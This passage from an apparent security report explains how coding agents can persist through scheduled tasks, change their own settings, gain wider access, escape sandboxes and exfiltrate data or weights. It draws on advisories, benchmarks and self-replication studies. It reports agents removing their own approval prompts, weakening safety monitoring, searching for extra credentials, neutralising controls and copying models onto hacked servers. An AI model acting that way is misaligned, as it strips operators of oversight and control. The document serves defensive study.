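That last limit has exceptions. If the user resumes the session, Claude Code restores most unexpired tasks but doesn't make up missed runs. If the user moves the session to the background, repeating tasks can continue without an open terminal. In some configurations, Claude Code can also save a task in the project folder when the user asks to keep it across sessions. Cancelling a task is therefore a more reliable way to stop it than closing the window.

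CodeBuddy Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, has a very similar scheduler. CodeBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks* gives the same limit of 50 tasks per session, but recurring tasks expire after three days instead of seven. The scheduler can also be turned off, and it too does not make up missed runs. If a suitable background process is already running for the project, it hosts the tasks, so a user looking for leftover tasks would need to check both that process and the open session.

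### Scheduled tasks in the cloud

A cloud scheduled task, which Anthropic used to call a routine, is a saved prompt with the code repositories and outside services the task can use. It runs on Anthropic's servers or an organisation's own, so it keeps running when the user's laptop is closed. It can start at set times, after an event on GitHub, or when another program calls it. Anthropic suggests it for jobs such as sorting new bug reports every weeknight or investigating an alert from a monitoring system.

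A user can create a scheduled task on the web, in the desktop app or by asking the agent. When creating a task by request, the agent asks about the schedule, repositories and prompt before saving. These questions are part of the conversation and not an enforced check, because the tool that creates the tasks needs no permission in Manual mode, according to Anthropic.

The later run can have broad access. It gets fresh copies of the chosen repositories, and in the default environment it can reach package registries, cloud providers and common development sites. It can also use and write to every outside service the user has connected, except any the user removes. Its code changes and messages appear under the user's name. A nightly check on the sales report might need only one repository, but by default it could also post in the company's chat if the user had connected it. Anthropic advises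 limiting the repositories, network access and connected services to what each task needs.

Anthropic treats a scheduled task's saved prompt as the run's assignment, so the agent carries it out rather than treating it as untrusted text. But the prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run, because the schedule proves only that an authorised session saved it earlier. If a hijacked agent planted a task containing the words "the user has approved this", the classifier should not count those words as approval, though the task could still do anything that didn't need approval.

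When another program starts the task, Claude Code labels any accompanying text as untrusted data, and the agent should follow instructions in that text only if the saved prompt says to. This gives some protection if somebody steals the key that starts the task.

*Automate work with routines*, an older version of Anthropic's documentation, stated that routine runs had no approval prompts. Most new runs now begin in auto mode, so the classifier reviews them. A run still pauses for the user if an action matches a rule that requires a prompt, or if the classifier has blocked too many actions.

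The rules on where a run can push code have loosened. Previously, a run could push only to branches with a special prefix unless the user lifted the restriction. Now the agent uses that prefix unless the prompt directs it elsewhere, and Anthropic recommends GitHub branch protection rules for anyone who needs a firm limit.

Company-wide rules may not automatically apply to scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. Anthropic notes that settings an administrator installs on employees' devices don't reach its cloud sessions. The documented remedy is to configure server-managed settings as well. Without them, an overnight task could take an action that the organisation forbids on every laptop.

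Users can view, pause or delete each task on the scheduled tasks page, which also lists past runs. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn the feature off for everyone, which also stops existing tasks. In the run history, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without reporting a failure, so users have to open the run and read the transcript to find out what the agent did.

Anthropic also offers desktop scheduled tasks, which start a new session on the user's own machine while the app is open. These tasks can access local files directly, and each has its own permission mode. When a run stops for approval, the user can choose "always allow", and later runs skip most of those prompts. Users can revoke these approvals and pause or delete the task on a page Anthropic provides. After a task is deleted, a folder containing its saved prompt stays on disk until the user removes the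 folder separately.

### Jobs created through a shell

An agent with a shell can also schedule work through the operating system, as it did for the sales report. The user reviews the command that creates the job in Manual mode, and the classifier reviews it in auto mode. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should block recurring jobs that would give lasting access. A sandbox that limits which files the command can change may also prevent it from creating the job.

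Once the job exists, the operating system starts it without going through Claude Code. The job's access depends on the account it runs under, and it doesn't appear in Claude Code's list of tasks. If the job starts a new Claude Code session, permission rules apply to that session, but they don't apply if the job runs an ordinary program. The table compares the three options, using Manual mode for the row on creation.

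| | Session task | Cloud task | Operating-system job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to create it | None required | None required | User reviews the shell command |
| What runs later | A prompt in the same session | A prompt in a cloud session | A program |
| What it can reach | Whatever the session can | The chosen repositories, network and connected services | Whatever its account can |
| Review of later actions | The session's permission mode | Usually the classifier | None by Claude Code |
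| When it ends | After seven days, or with the session in most cases | For recurring tasks, when someone pauses or deletes them | When someone removes it |
| Where to see and cancel it | In the session, by asking the agent | On the scheduled tasks page | In the operating system's own scheduler |

The session task is the least worrying of these, mainly because it expires. The cloud task and the operating-system job are harder to rank. Claude Code reviews the creation of the operating-system job but not its later actions, and roughly the reverse is true of the cloud task. If an unwanted task has a vague prompt, reviewing its actions is probably more useful than reviewing its creation, because the harm depends on what the agent chooses to do when the task runs.

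### How well agents persist when told to

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can achieve persistence on ordinary computer systems. In each of its 203 main tasks, the agent starts with limited access to an isolated machine that an attacker has supposedly already entered, and is told to establish lasting access. The tasks cover seven categories of persistence, including services, accounts and scheduled jobs.

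The evaluators then try to disrupt what the agent has set up by revoking its original credentials, stopping processes, restarting services or rebooting the machine, depending on the task. Automatic checks require fresh evidence that the agent's access still works, so an old log entry doesn't count. The agent also fails if it has damaged the machine's legitimate services or relied on a stray background process instead of the system's own mechanisms.

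Using the same basic agent software, five models succeeded on between 27.6% (Kimi K2.6) and 42.4% (GPT-5.6-sol) of tasks, with a task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.6-sol scored 44.8%, the highest figure in the study, but some of the apparent improvement comes from leaving out 22 tasks on which Codex's safety policy blocked all three attempts. If those tasks count as failures, the score falls to 39.9%, lower than with the basic software.

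The researchers scored each attempt at six stages, from writing a valid file to surviving a restart. Success rates fell most between writing the file and getting the operating system to register it. GLM-5.2, for instance, wrote valid files in 58.6% of tasks but registered them in only 43.3%. Scheduled and event-triggered jobs were among the hardest, succeeding 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 40% or more for services and accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents struggle when a mistake produces no immediate error message, as happens with a job that isn't due until later.

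On 128 tasks run both with and without security controls such as signature checks, the controls cut success rates from 18.8–40.6% to 5.5–13.3%. Agents often mistook a policy refusal for an ordinary error and repeated nearly the same command, but in some successful cases the agent had neutralised one of the controls. On a separate set of 65 tasks that required persistence across several machines, success rates ranged from 10.8% to 29.2%.

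These results provide little evidence about memory or instruction files. The benchmark tests the mechanisms of operating systems and server software, where registration was the main obstacle. A note in Claude Code's memory needs no comparable registration because Claude Code loads it automatically. The rates are also probably out of date because stronger models have appeared since.

The results also don't show whether any of these agents would seek persistence unprompted. Chen and colleagues gave every agent persistence as its objective, so a success shows that the agent could follow the instruction. The failures aren't evidence of reluctance either, since many came from technical mistakes after the agent had begun. To test inclination, researchers would need to give agents unrelated work, leave persistence available, and record whether they pursued it unasked. The agent that creates an unwanted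 nightly job is closer to that situation than anything in the benchmark.

### What the defaults block, review and allow

By default, Claude Code blocks none of the six carriers in the next table. For each one, the table shows what happens in Manual mode when the agent creates or changes it, and what happens when it later takes effect.

| Carrier | Creating or changing it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
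| Auto memory | Allowed, with a notice | Loads without review |
| Instruction file in the project | Reviewed by the user | Loads without review, except imports from outside the folder |
| Skill | Reviewed by the user if the agent writes its files | Reviewed when the agent runs it |
| Session task | Allowed | Session's permission mode applies |
| Cloud task | Allowed | Usually reviewed by the classifier |
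| Operating-system job | Reviewed by the user | Outside Claude Code's control |

Auto mode, now the usual default, relaxes the second row. In this mode, only edits to protected paths go to the classifier, so whether an edit to an instruction file is checked depends on where the file is. A user who wants to approve every edit to the file can write an ask rule for it, which Anthropic says still forces a prompt in auto mode. Codex's workspace-write mode draws a similar line, since its read-only folders would not include an AGENTS.md file in the main project folder.

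OpenClaw skills go through several scans before publication, but once installed they run without a sandbox, and their later actions are largely allowed rather than reviewed.

Blocking a carrier in Claude Code usually means turning off a feature. Auto memory, the session scheduler and cloud tasks can each be switched off, and a setting can restrict instruction files to the organisation's own. Jobs created through a shell have no separate switch. The surest way to block them is to deny the agent shell access, which also prevents much of the work that people use a coding agent for.

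## Changing settings and gaining wider access

Agent products often keep permission settings in ordinary files on the machine where the agent works. An agent that can edit those files can change its own permissions. An agent can also exceed the access its operator granted without changing any settings, for example by using a password it finds in a file, inheriting another agent's permissions or escaping its sandbox.

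### Why editing settings is different

Suppose the agent repairing the sales report has to wait for approval each time it runs the report program. Wanting only to finish the job, it adds one line to its settings file that removes the approval prompt. Someone would probably notice a mistake in the report program because the report would come out wrong, but a missing prompt causes no visible fault. Later actions that the user would have reviewed now run without review.

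MITRE's ATLAS entry *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes such as rewriting an agent's system prompt, replacing its knowledge sources and altering the settings of connected tools. An attacker could use these changes to send the agent's output to a malicious service or to switch off a control that requires a person's approval.

An agent can weaken safeguards without an attacker's involvement. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

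Changes to settings fit ATT&CK's Defense Impairment tactic only if they weaken a defence. The closest technique in MITRE's *Defense Impairment* is Disable or Modify Tools, which includes changing or deleting the configuration files of security tools. Human intruders have done similar things for years. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, for example, the hacking group Sandworm Team changed Windows settings to lower internet security (MITRE, *Disable or Modify Tools*, 2026).

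The table applies the two catalogues to four changes an agent might make. The matches are illustrative and follow MITRE's descriptions.

| Change | Modify AI Agent Configuration (ATLAS) | Defense Impairment (ATT&CK) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the agent's approval prompts | Yes | Yes, closest to Disable or Modify Tools |
| Replace a source the agent consults for facts | Yes | No clear match |
| Turn off a cloud service's activity log | No | Yes, as Disable or Modify Cloud Log |
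| Loosen the access rights on a folder | Only if it holds agent configuration | Yes, as File and Directory Permissions Modification |

A reviewer who used only ATT&CK could miss the second change, and one who used only ATLAS could miss the third.

### Protected paths and administrators' settings

Protected paths are files and folders that stay off limits or need extra review, even though the agent may edit the rest of the project. Codex and Claude Code both protect version history and configuration files this way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a project's version-history entry is only a pointer to a folder stored elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too.

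This protection lasts only while something enforces it. In Codex, that is the sandbox, which full-access mode removes. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 widely used agents and found that ten, including Codex, could modify their own configuration files when run in a mode without approval prompts. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user. The Claude Code result is from version 2.1.88 and may not hold for current versions, in which bypassPermissions mode allows such edits.

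An agent that edits a user's settings file cannot override settings that an administrator has fixed. In Codex's auto-review, for example, a user can write a policy for the reviewer in a local configuration file, so an agent that could edit this file could, in principle, loosen the rules for its own reviewer. But according to OpenAI, an organisation's managed policy takes precedence over the local one, and administrators can also restrict who or what may review approval requests.

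Some agents can change their settings through a tool as well as by editing a file, and protecting the file's path does not necessarily restrict the tool. OpenClaw has a tool for changing the configuration of its gateway, the central program that connects the agent to chat services, users and the machines where commands run. Only the owner can use this tool, but the agent works on the owner's behalf. OpenClaw therefore had a guard that checked the agent's proposed changes against a list of protected settings.

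OpenClaw's developers kept the list of settings that the agent couldn't change by hand, and it fell behind as they added settings. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry from 25 April, lists the sandbox policy among the settings that the guard failed to cover, which a hijacked agent could have changed permanently. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), from 5 May, describes the cause and the fix. Since version 2026.4.23, the guard has let the agent change only a few settings for prompts, models and when it responds to mentions.

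A list of forbidden settings leaves each new setting unprotected until someone adds it, whereas a list of permitted settings protects new ones by default, so forgetting to add one causes an inconvenience at worst. Protected paths are closer to a list of forbidden settings, because they name exceptions inside a folder that the agent can otherwise write to. The people who maintain these paths need to update them whenever a product starts reading its configuration from a new location.

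The April advisory rates its problem as medium severity, on the grounds that an outsider could not take over the gateway directly. The May advisory rates a very similar problem as high because OpenClaw does not treat the model as trusted, and this guard was the boundary between the model and the operator's settings. The higher rating seems more appropriate for an agent that reads web pages and strangers' messages, since planted text could be enough to hijack it.

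### Credentials within reach

An agent often needs passwords, access tokens or keys to use other services. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* reports that people frequently store these in configuration files for convenience, even though dedicated secret vaults exist. Anyone who can read the file may then be able to reach the services without going through the agent or its permission scheme.

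OpenClaw's maintainers say much the same in their threat model. They rate the remaining risk of token theft as high because OpenClaw stores tokens as plain text, currently protected only by file permissions. They recommend encrypting stored tokens and replacing them regularly. Encryption would help most if someone copied a backup. It would probably help less against a hijacked agent, since OpenClaw has to be able to decrypt the tokens to use them. Regular replacement would at least limit how long a stolen token works.

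File permissions have a similar weakness. They stop other accounts on the machine from accessing a file, but a coding agent usually runs under its user's account and can read whatever the user can.

Permission schemes tend to be stricter about changing things than about reading them. Codex's reviewer checks for attempts to search for credentials, but the agent can read a password in a project file without triggering a review, because that is routine work inside the sandbox. Codex's newer permission profiles can deny access to particular files, and the cloud version removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. Removing secrets is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a suspicious action.

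Network limits can restrict what an agent does with a credential it finds. Codex's network policy, for example, blocks addresses on the local machine and private networks unless the user makes an exception. Without an exception, an agent with the password to an internal database could not connect to it.

### Permissions passed between agents

An agent can also gain access from another agent. Suppose the sales-report agent asks a subagent to read web pages about an error message. The subagent needs only a tool for fetching pages, but with Claude Code's defaults it also inherits the shell. If one of the pages contains planted instructions, the agent reading them can run commands. Giving the subagent a shorter tool list, as Anthropic suggests, would avoid this.

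Shared credentials make it harder to narrow an agent's access. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, any program that holds the gateway's shared token or password has full operator access, even if it labels a request with narrower permissions. An operator who gives a second agent this token so it can read old conversations also gives it the power to change settings. OpenClaw advises against sharing these credentials with untrusted callers and recommends separate gateways for groups that warrant different levels of trust.

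One OpenClaw feature shows what narrowing looks like in practice. It lets a person use the control page remotely through a trusted plugin, so it concerns people rather than agents, but the same rule would work for both. Each grant has a ceiling, and the person receives only the permissions that are both under the ceiling and within their own current authority:

effective permissions = ceiling ∩ current authority

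A person who now has only read permission cannot write, even if the ceiling allows writing. OpenClaw issues no reusable token for this access, so revoking the grant ends the access.

There is little evidence yet about how often delegation between agents goes wrong. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and found only one that concerned communication between agents. They attribute the low number to how new such systems are and keep the category in their threat model.

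### The confused deputy

The confused deputy is a much older problem in computer security, in which someone induces a program with wider rights than their own to use those rights for them. The program is the deputy, and it is confused about whose request it is carrying out.

For example, a contractor may have no access to a company's sales database but be able to comment on its bug reports. The contractor writes a comment asking for last quarter's figures by customer. An agent with access to the database reads the comment while fixing a bug, treats the request as part of the job and posts the figures in reply. The contractor now has data the company never meant them to see. This took no stolen password or change in permissions, because the database checked the agent's permissions rather than the contractor's.

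An agent asked to summarise a document may follow an instruction inside it and delete files. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this implicit privilege escalation in *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security. They trace it to the way language models receive instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no strict division between them.

Agents are unusually easy to confuse because they will consider almost any request put into words. An ordinary program acts as a deputy only in the ways its programmers built.

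In Anthropic's incident log, an agent searched for extra credentials after a login error. This differs from the case of the contractor's comment because the agent exceeded its authority on its own initiative, without being prompted by someone who lacked the necessary rights. Checking where a request came from would help with the contractor's comment but not with the login error, while giving the agent fewer rights would help with both.

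Zhang and colleagues describe designs that keep the user's instructions and outside data in separate channels, so that the data cannot override the instructions. These designs give firm guarantees, but developers have to rebuild much of the system, and the agent becomes less able to adapt to what it reads. Developers can instead train models to resist known attacks, which is more flexible but gives little protection against other kinds of attack.

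### Exposed control interfaces

On 25 January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. MITRE's case study AML.CS0048 reports that the researcher could obtain credentials for a variety of connected applications from the agent's configuration file. It also reports that the researcher gained root access (full administrative control) inside the agent's container by prompting the agent through its chat interface.

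The second outcome closely resembles a confused deputy problem, because the agent used its own rights on behalf of a researcher who had none on these machines. The container may have blocked access to the rest of the machine, but it did not protect the connected applications, whose credentials would work from anywhere.

OpenClaw's documentation now describes several defaults that address this. The gateway requires authentication and refuses connections if authentication hasn't been set up. On an ordinary computer, it accepts connections only from the same machine. Inside a container, it listens more widely so that the container's network can reach it, but it won't start this way without authentication. OpenClaw advises operators who need remote access to use a private network service or a strict firewall.

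### The one-click compromise

In AML.CS0050, which MITRE dates to 1 February, a researcher showed that clicking a malicious link could let an attacker take over the user's OpenClaw installation within milliseconds. According to MITRE, the attacker could then change the configuration to disable user confirmation, leave the sandbox and run commands directly on the host machine.

GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) describes a flaw that could expose a user's access token because the control page accepted a new gateway address without asking the user. Anyone who received the token had operator-level access. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it by making users confirm a new address.

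One of the defaults that address the exposed interfaces is to accept connections only from the same machine. It did not help here because the connection came from the user's own browser, which was running on that machine.

The fix closed one route to operator access but did not reduce what an operator can do. OpenClaw trusts anyone who has authenticated to the gateway, so another stolen token could have similar consequences. This trust is reasonable for software that one person runs for themselves, because the owner has to be able to change the settings, but it means the token needs as much protection as the machine.

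The case also shows how changing settings can lead to wider access. The escape was possible because the change gave the sandbox new rules, more than because the sandbox failed to enforce the old ones.

### Escape from the sandbox

Suwansathit and colleagues found across their 470 advisories that escalation in agent systems often involves rewriting the policy that governs what the agent may run. In conventional software, attackers more often exploit errors in a program's memory handling or flaws in the core of the operating system.

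Their figures support focusing on settings and access control, at least for OpenClaw. The gateway accounted for 121 advisories (26%), 54 of them high or critical in severity. The container boundary accounted for 39 (8%), 16 of them high or critical. Container problems were therefore much less common than gateway problems but about as likely to be serious (41%, compared with 45%). These numbers partly reflect where researchers chose to look, since 73 of the advisories came from a single coordinated audit.

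Suwansathit and colleagues also found that OpenClaw did not enforce the sandbox's isolation itself, so the strength of the sandbox depended on how the operator had configured the underlying container software. Two installations with the sandbox switched on could offer very different protection, and a mapping that recorded only whether the sandbox was on would not show the difference. OpenClaw puts the word "dangerously" in the names of the container settings that weaken isolation, and advises users to leave dangerous switches off in production.

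A container can also work as intended and still leave sensitive data exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. It recommends this setup only for trusted projects and advises users to monitor Codex's activity.

A permission scheme can review an agent's request to leave the sandbox, but if a flaw lets commands run outside it, there is no request to review. Defence then depends on updates, sound configuration and any limits outside the agent software.

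### How untrusted text gains authority

Model developers have tried to reduce confusion between instructions and data by ranking text by source. OpenAI uses five ranks, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. It trains its models to prioritize higher-ranked text when instructions conflict. A web page normally arrives as tool output, so the model should follow the user's request over a conflicting instruction hidden in the page.

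Li and colleagues found in a September 2026 study that text can rise through these ranks. Suppose the sales-report agent reads a planted instruction on a web page and saves it in a project instruction file. The next session loads the instruction from that file with the rank of a user or system message. The researchers call this context privilege escalation. The term also covers gains in reach, as when text from one session starts to affect a whole project or all of a user's projects.

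To see how common the problem was, they first looked for every source the 12 agents load text from. They confirmed 282 sources by placing random markers in them and checking that the markers appeared in requests to the model. Text from 183 of these (65%) entered at system rank. The agents differed in how much trust they gave the same kind of source. For example, Codex and Claude Code load project instruction files at user rank, while OpenClaw, Cline and several others load them at system rank.

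The researchers then listed 1,761 possible paths from a less privileged source to a more privileged one and tested each in two rounds. In the first round, they checked whether the agent would copy an instruction to the more privileged source. In the second, they removed the original instruction and gave the agent an unrelated task to see whether it would follow the copy.

With GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the more privileged source on 1,315 paths (75%), and the agent followed it on 1,034 (59%). The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gave almost the same results, 73% and 58%. Claude Code followed the instruction on 78% of its paths with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% with Claude Opus 4.6.

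These percentages are shares of paths, not the chance that an attack on a real user would succeed. OpenClaw alone supplied 468 of the 1,761 paths. The planted instructions asked for something harmless, such as adding a tag to the reply, and models may be more likely to refuse a request that looks dangerous. But Li and colleagues used a simple template for every instruction and expect that a skilled attacker could do better. The safest conclusion is that the route exists in all 12 agents and that the ranking of text does not close it.

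They propose three defences. Developers could load text from fewer sources, filter out instructions that try to gain a higher rank, and publish a context manifest that lists every source an agent loads, with its rank and how widely it applies. The manifest is based on the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

A manifest may be the most useful of the three for mapping, though it would block nothing by itself. A team cannot protect an instruction file that it doesn't know the agent reads, and Li and colleagues found that developers often do not document these sources clearly. Filtering is probably the weakest defence, because attackers can reword an instruction. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which attackers adapted to even advanced protections against planted instructions and got past them.

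Li and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all 12 agents. The makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions that mitigate the problems.

Existing permission schemes can also help, because the text usually gains its rank when the agent writes to a file, and a scheme can block that edit or require a person to review it. Review works best if the approval prompt shows the text the agent wants to save, since a person who sees only the file's name has little reason to refuse.

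### What happens by default

The table compares three products in their usual interactive setups. Codex can write inside the workspace, with approval on request. Claude Code runs in auto mode with the sandbox off. OpenClaw has one trusted operator.

| Action | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's own settings | Reviewed | Reviewed by the classifier in most cases | Blocked in the settings tool, with a few exceptions |
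| Read a credential in a project file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run a command that changes something outside the project | Reviewed | Reviewed by the classifier | Allowed |

The clearest gap is that all three products let agents read credentials. The products cannot easily distinguish a password from other text in a project, and requiring permission to open each file would make an agent very slow to use. Users can avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the project.

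Delegation is hard to place in the table because its outcome depends on what the second agent does. The confused deputy has no row either. In that case, the agent's tool use passes the permission check, and only a reviewer who knows what the user asked for can tell that the request came from someone else.

OpenClaw is the most permissive of the three about commands. By default, it runs them on the host without approval prompts for a trusted single operator. It describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, not as a way to isolate hostile users from one another. For tighter limits, OpenClaw publishes a hardened baseline that keeps the gateway local, denies commands and stops the agent from starting or messaging other sessions. The operator then selectively turns tools back on for trusted agents.

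## Moving data or model weights out

In ATT&CK, Exfiltration is the stage at which data leaves the operator's systems. An agent that reads a confidential file has not leaked it before that point. With agents, people also use the word for copying the agent's instructions and memory, or the model itself. Each kind of exfiltration requires different access, and a control that works against one can be useless against another.

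### Three meanings of exfiltration

The most familiar meaning is sending out an operator's data. The agent repairing the sales report might email last quarter's customer figures to the wrong address. It needs only read access to the figures and one tool that can send information.

An agent could also copy its instructions and memory so that another instance can continue its work. For the sales-report agent, these would be a few text files, such as the project's instruction file and the agent's saved notes. The new instance would also need agent software and an account or key for using a model. Agent products already offer authorised versions of this, such as cloud scheduled tasks that start a new session from a saved prompt. Copying becomes a problem when the new instance runs somewhere the operator doesn't know about, or under an account the operator didn't provide.

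The third meaning is copying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. An agent self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights to computers its operator does not control. Self-replication also requires the copy to work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from February 2026, defines it as deploying "a complete, functional replica" on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software they run on.

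| What leaves | Usual size | Access needed | What a copy still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's data | From a few characters upwards | Read access and a way to send | Nothing |
| Instructions and memory | Kilobytes | Read access to the agent's files, and an account or key for a model | The company that hosts the model |
| Model weights | Many gigabytes | Read access to the weights, a fast connection, and a destination with suitable chips | Whoever owns the destination |

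### Hosted and local weights

When an agent uses a hosted model such as Claude or GPT, the software on the user's machine sends text to the provider and gets text back. The weights stay on the provider's servers. An agent on a programmer's laptop normally can't access its own weights, even with every approval prompt switched off. It would first have to break into the provider's systems.

People can gain unauthorized access to a model without obtaining its weights, as happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The access lasted several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

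An agent running an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can copy those weights if the model runs on the same machine and the agent's account can read the files. Copying published weights reveals no secret, so the main concern is a working copy that nobody is managing. If the operator has trained the model further on private material, the weights may also be worth stealing.

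AI developers are a special case because some of their agents work on the systems where they train and test new models. In a risk assessment, Anthropic lists "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as a risk pathway and model weight security as one of the measures that could block such pathways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. OpenAI also monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and it paused any such work that did not meet the new requirements.

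### Why tool names are a poor guide

Sending customer figures to a stranger fits ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic, whichever tool the agent uses. If an adversary hijacks the agent and gets it to put sensitive information into an ordinary tool call, ATLAS's Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is a closer match. Stolen weights also fit ATLAS's Exfiltration tactic, since they are AI artifacts. An agent that copies its notes to start another instance is harder to classify, because the notes are data but the catalogues' exfiltration entries are about theft, and the agent's purpose is to keep working.

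Tool names are not enough to distinguish legitimate transfers from exfiltration, because the same tool can do both. An email tool can send the sales report to the sales manager or to a competitor. A web request can carry information out in its address and form fields. An agent may upload code to the company's private repository or to a public one, and even the private one could be the wrong place for a file of customer names. An agent with a shell can send email, make web requests and upload code.

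A reviewer needs to know what the tool call contains, where it is going, who can read it there and whether the user asked for it. A permission scheme that reviews every email would count as covering the email tool, but its protection depends on whether the approval prompt shows the recipient and the attachment. A rule that allows all uploads to a code-hosting service is much broader than it looks, because it covers strangers' projects as well as the company's.

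### Limits on destination, size and access

A network allowlist names the sites that an agent's commands can reach. It would stop an upload to an unknown server, however persuasive the agent's reason. It is less effective with large shared services, because a rule for a whole domain cannot separate the company's account from anyone else's. SecurityBrief UK reported that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, one agent used GitHub and other online services in ways that broke the test's boundaries. Security monitoring had first flagged unusual data transfers.

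An allowlist also has to cover every tool that can send data. A connected email service, for example, runs outside Claude Code's sandbox and needs its own rule. The isolation has to be set up correctly too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to another company's misconfigured test environment, which let Claude models reach the internet.

Transfer limits, which cap how much data can leave in a given time, work much better for weights than for anything else. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model that researchers have tested for self-replication, takes up about 119 GB, so moving it at one gigabyte a day would take about four months. An agent's saved notes take up only kilobytes and a password even less, so no practical size limit would stop either from leaving.

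The third measure is to keep weights out of the agent's workspace. An operator can run an open-weight model on a separate server, so the agent's machine holds only the server's address. This gives a local model much the same protection as a hosted one, provided the workspace doesn't contain a password for the server. It doesn't protect the operator's data, which the agent usually has to read to do its job.

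### Tests of replication up to 2025

Most of the early evidence comes from tests of separate skills. AISI's RepliBench has 20 evaluations in areas such as obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, and setting up and maintaining a copy. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without being noticed.

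Other tests from 2025 gave mixed results. In a study by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the destination. The benchmark *SOCK* (September 2025) found "significant obstacles" to persistent self-replication, including keeping track of context and making decisions across several agents. None of this work showed an agent breaking into a machine and setting up a copy of itself there in one continuous attempt.

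### The end-to-end test of May 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran that test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a server and install a working model there, along with the software that turns it into an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The servers were easy targets. Each ran an application with one simple weakness and had none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally add. The application also held login details for the machine, which real applications rarely do. The agents knew the target's address, and the target had the storage and graphics processors (GPUs) to run the model.

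Some agents refused the task, and Air and colleagues leave those attempts out of their headline rates. The last column below gives the rates with those attempts included.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
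| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The second column matters most for interpreting the results. Claude and GPT are hosted models, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to copy, and only the Qwen models copied themselves. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore shows that it could break into a weak server and install a model there, not that it could copy its own weights.

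Breaking into the target was often easier than the steps that followed. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 attempts but copied the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. AISI had also found that later stages were harder than early ones in its separate tasks. Among Claude models, this difficulty had largely disappeared by Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4.

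The comparison between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4, which both scored 33%, is less reliable. GPT-5.4's result comes from 36 attempts and is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%. The researchers also used different agent software for the two models and let the Qwen agent hand the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, starting from machines that earlier agents had set up, succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene again. However, the researchers had arranged for each copy to find its next target, and a success rate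 cannot be estimated from a single successful chain.

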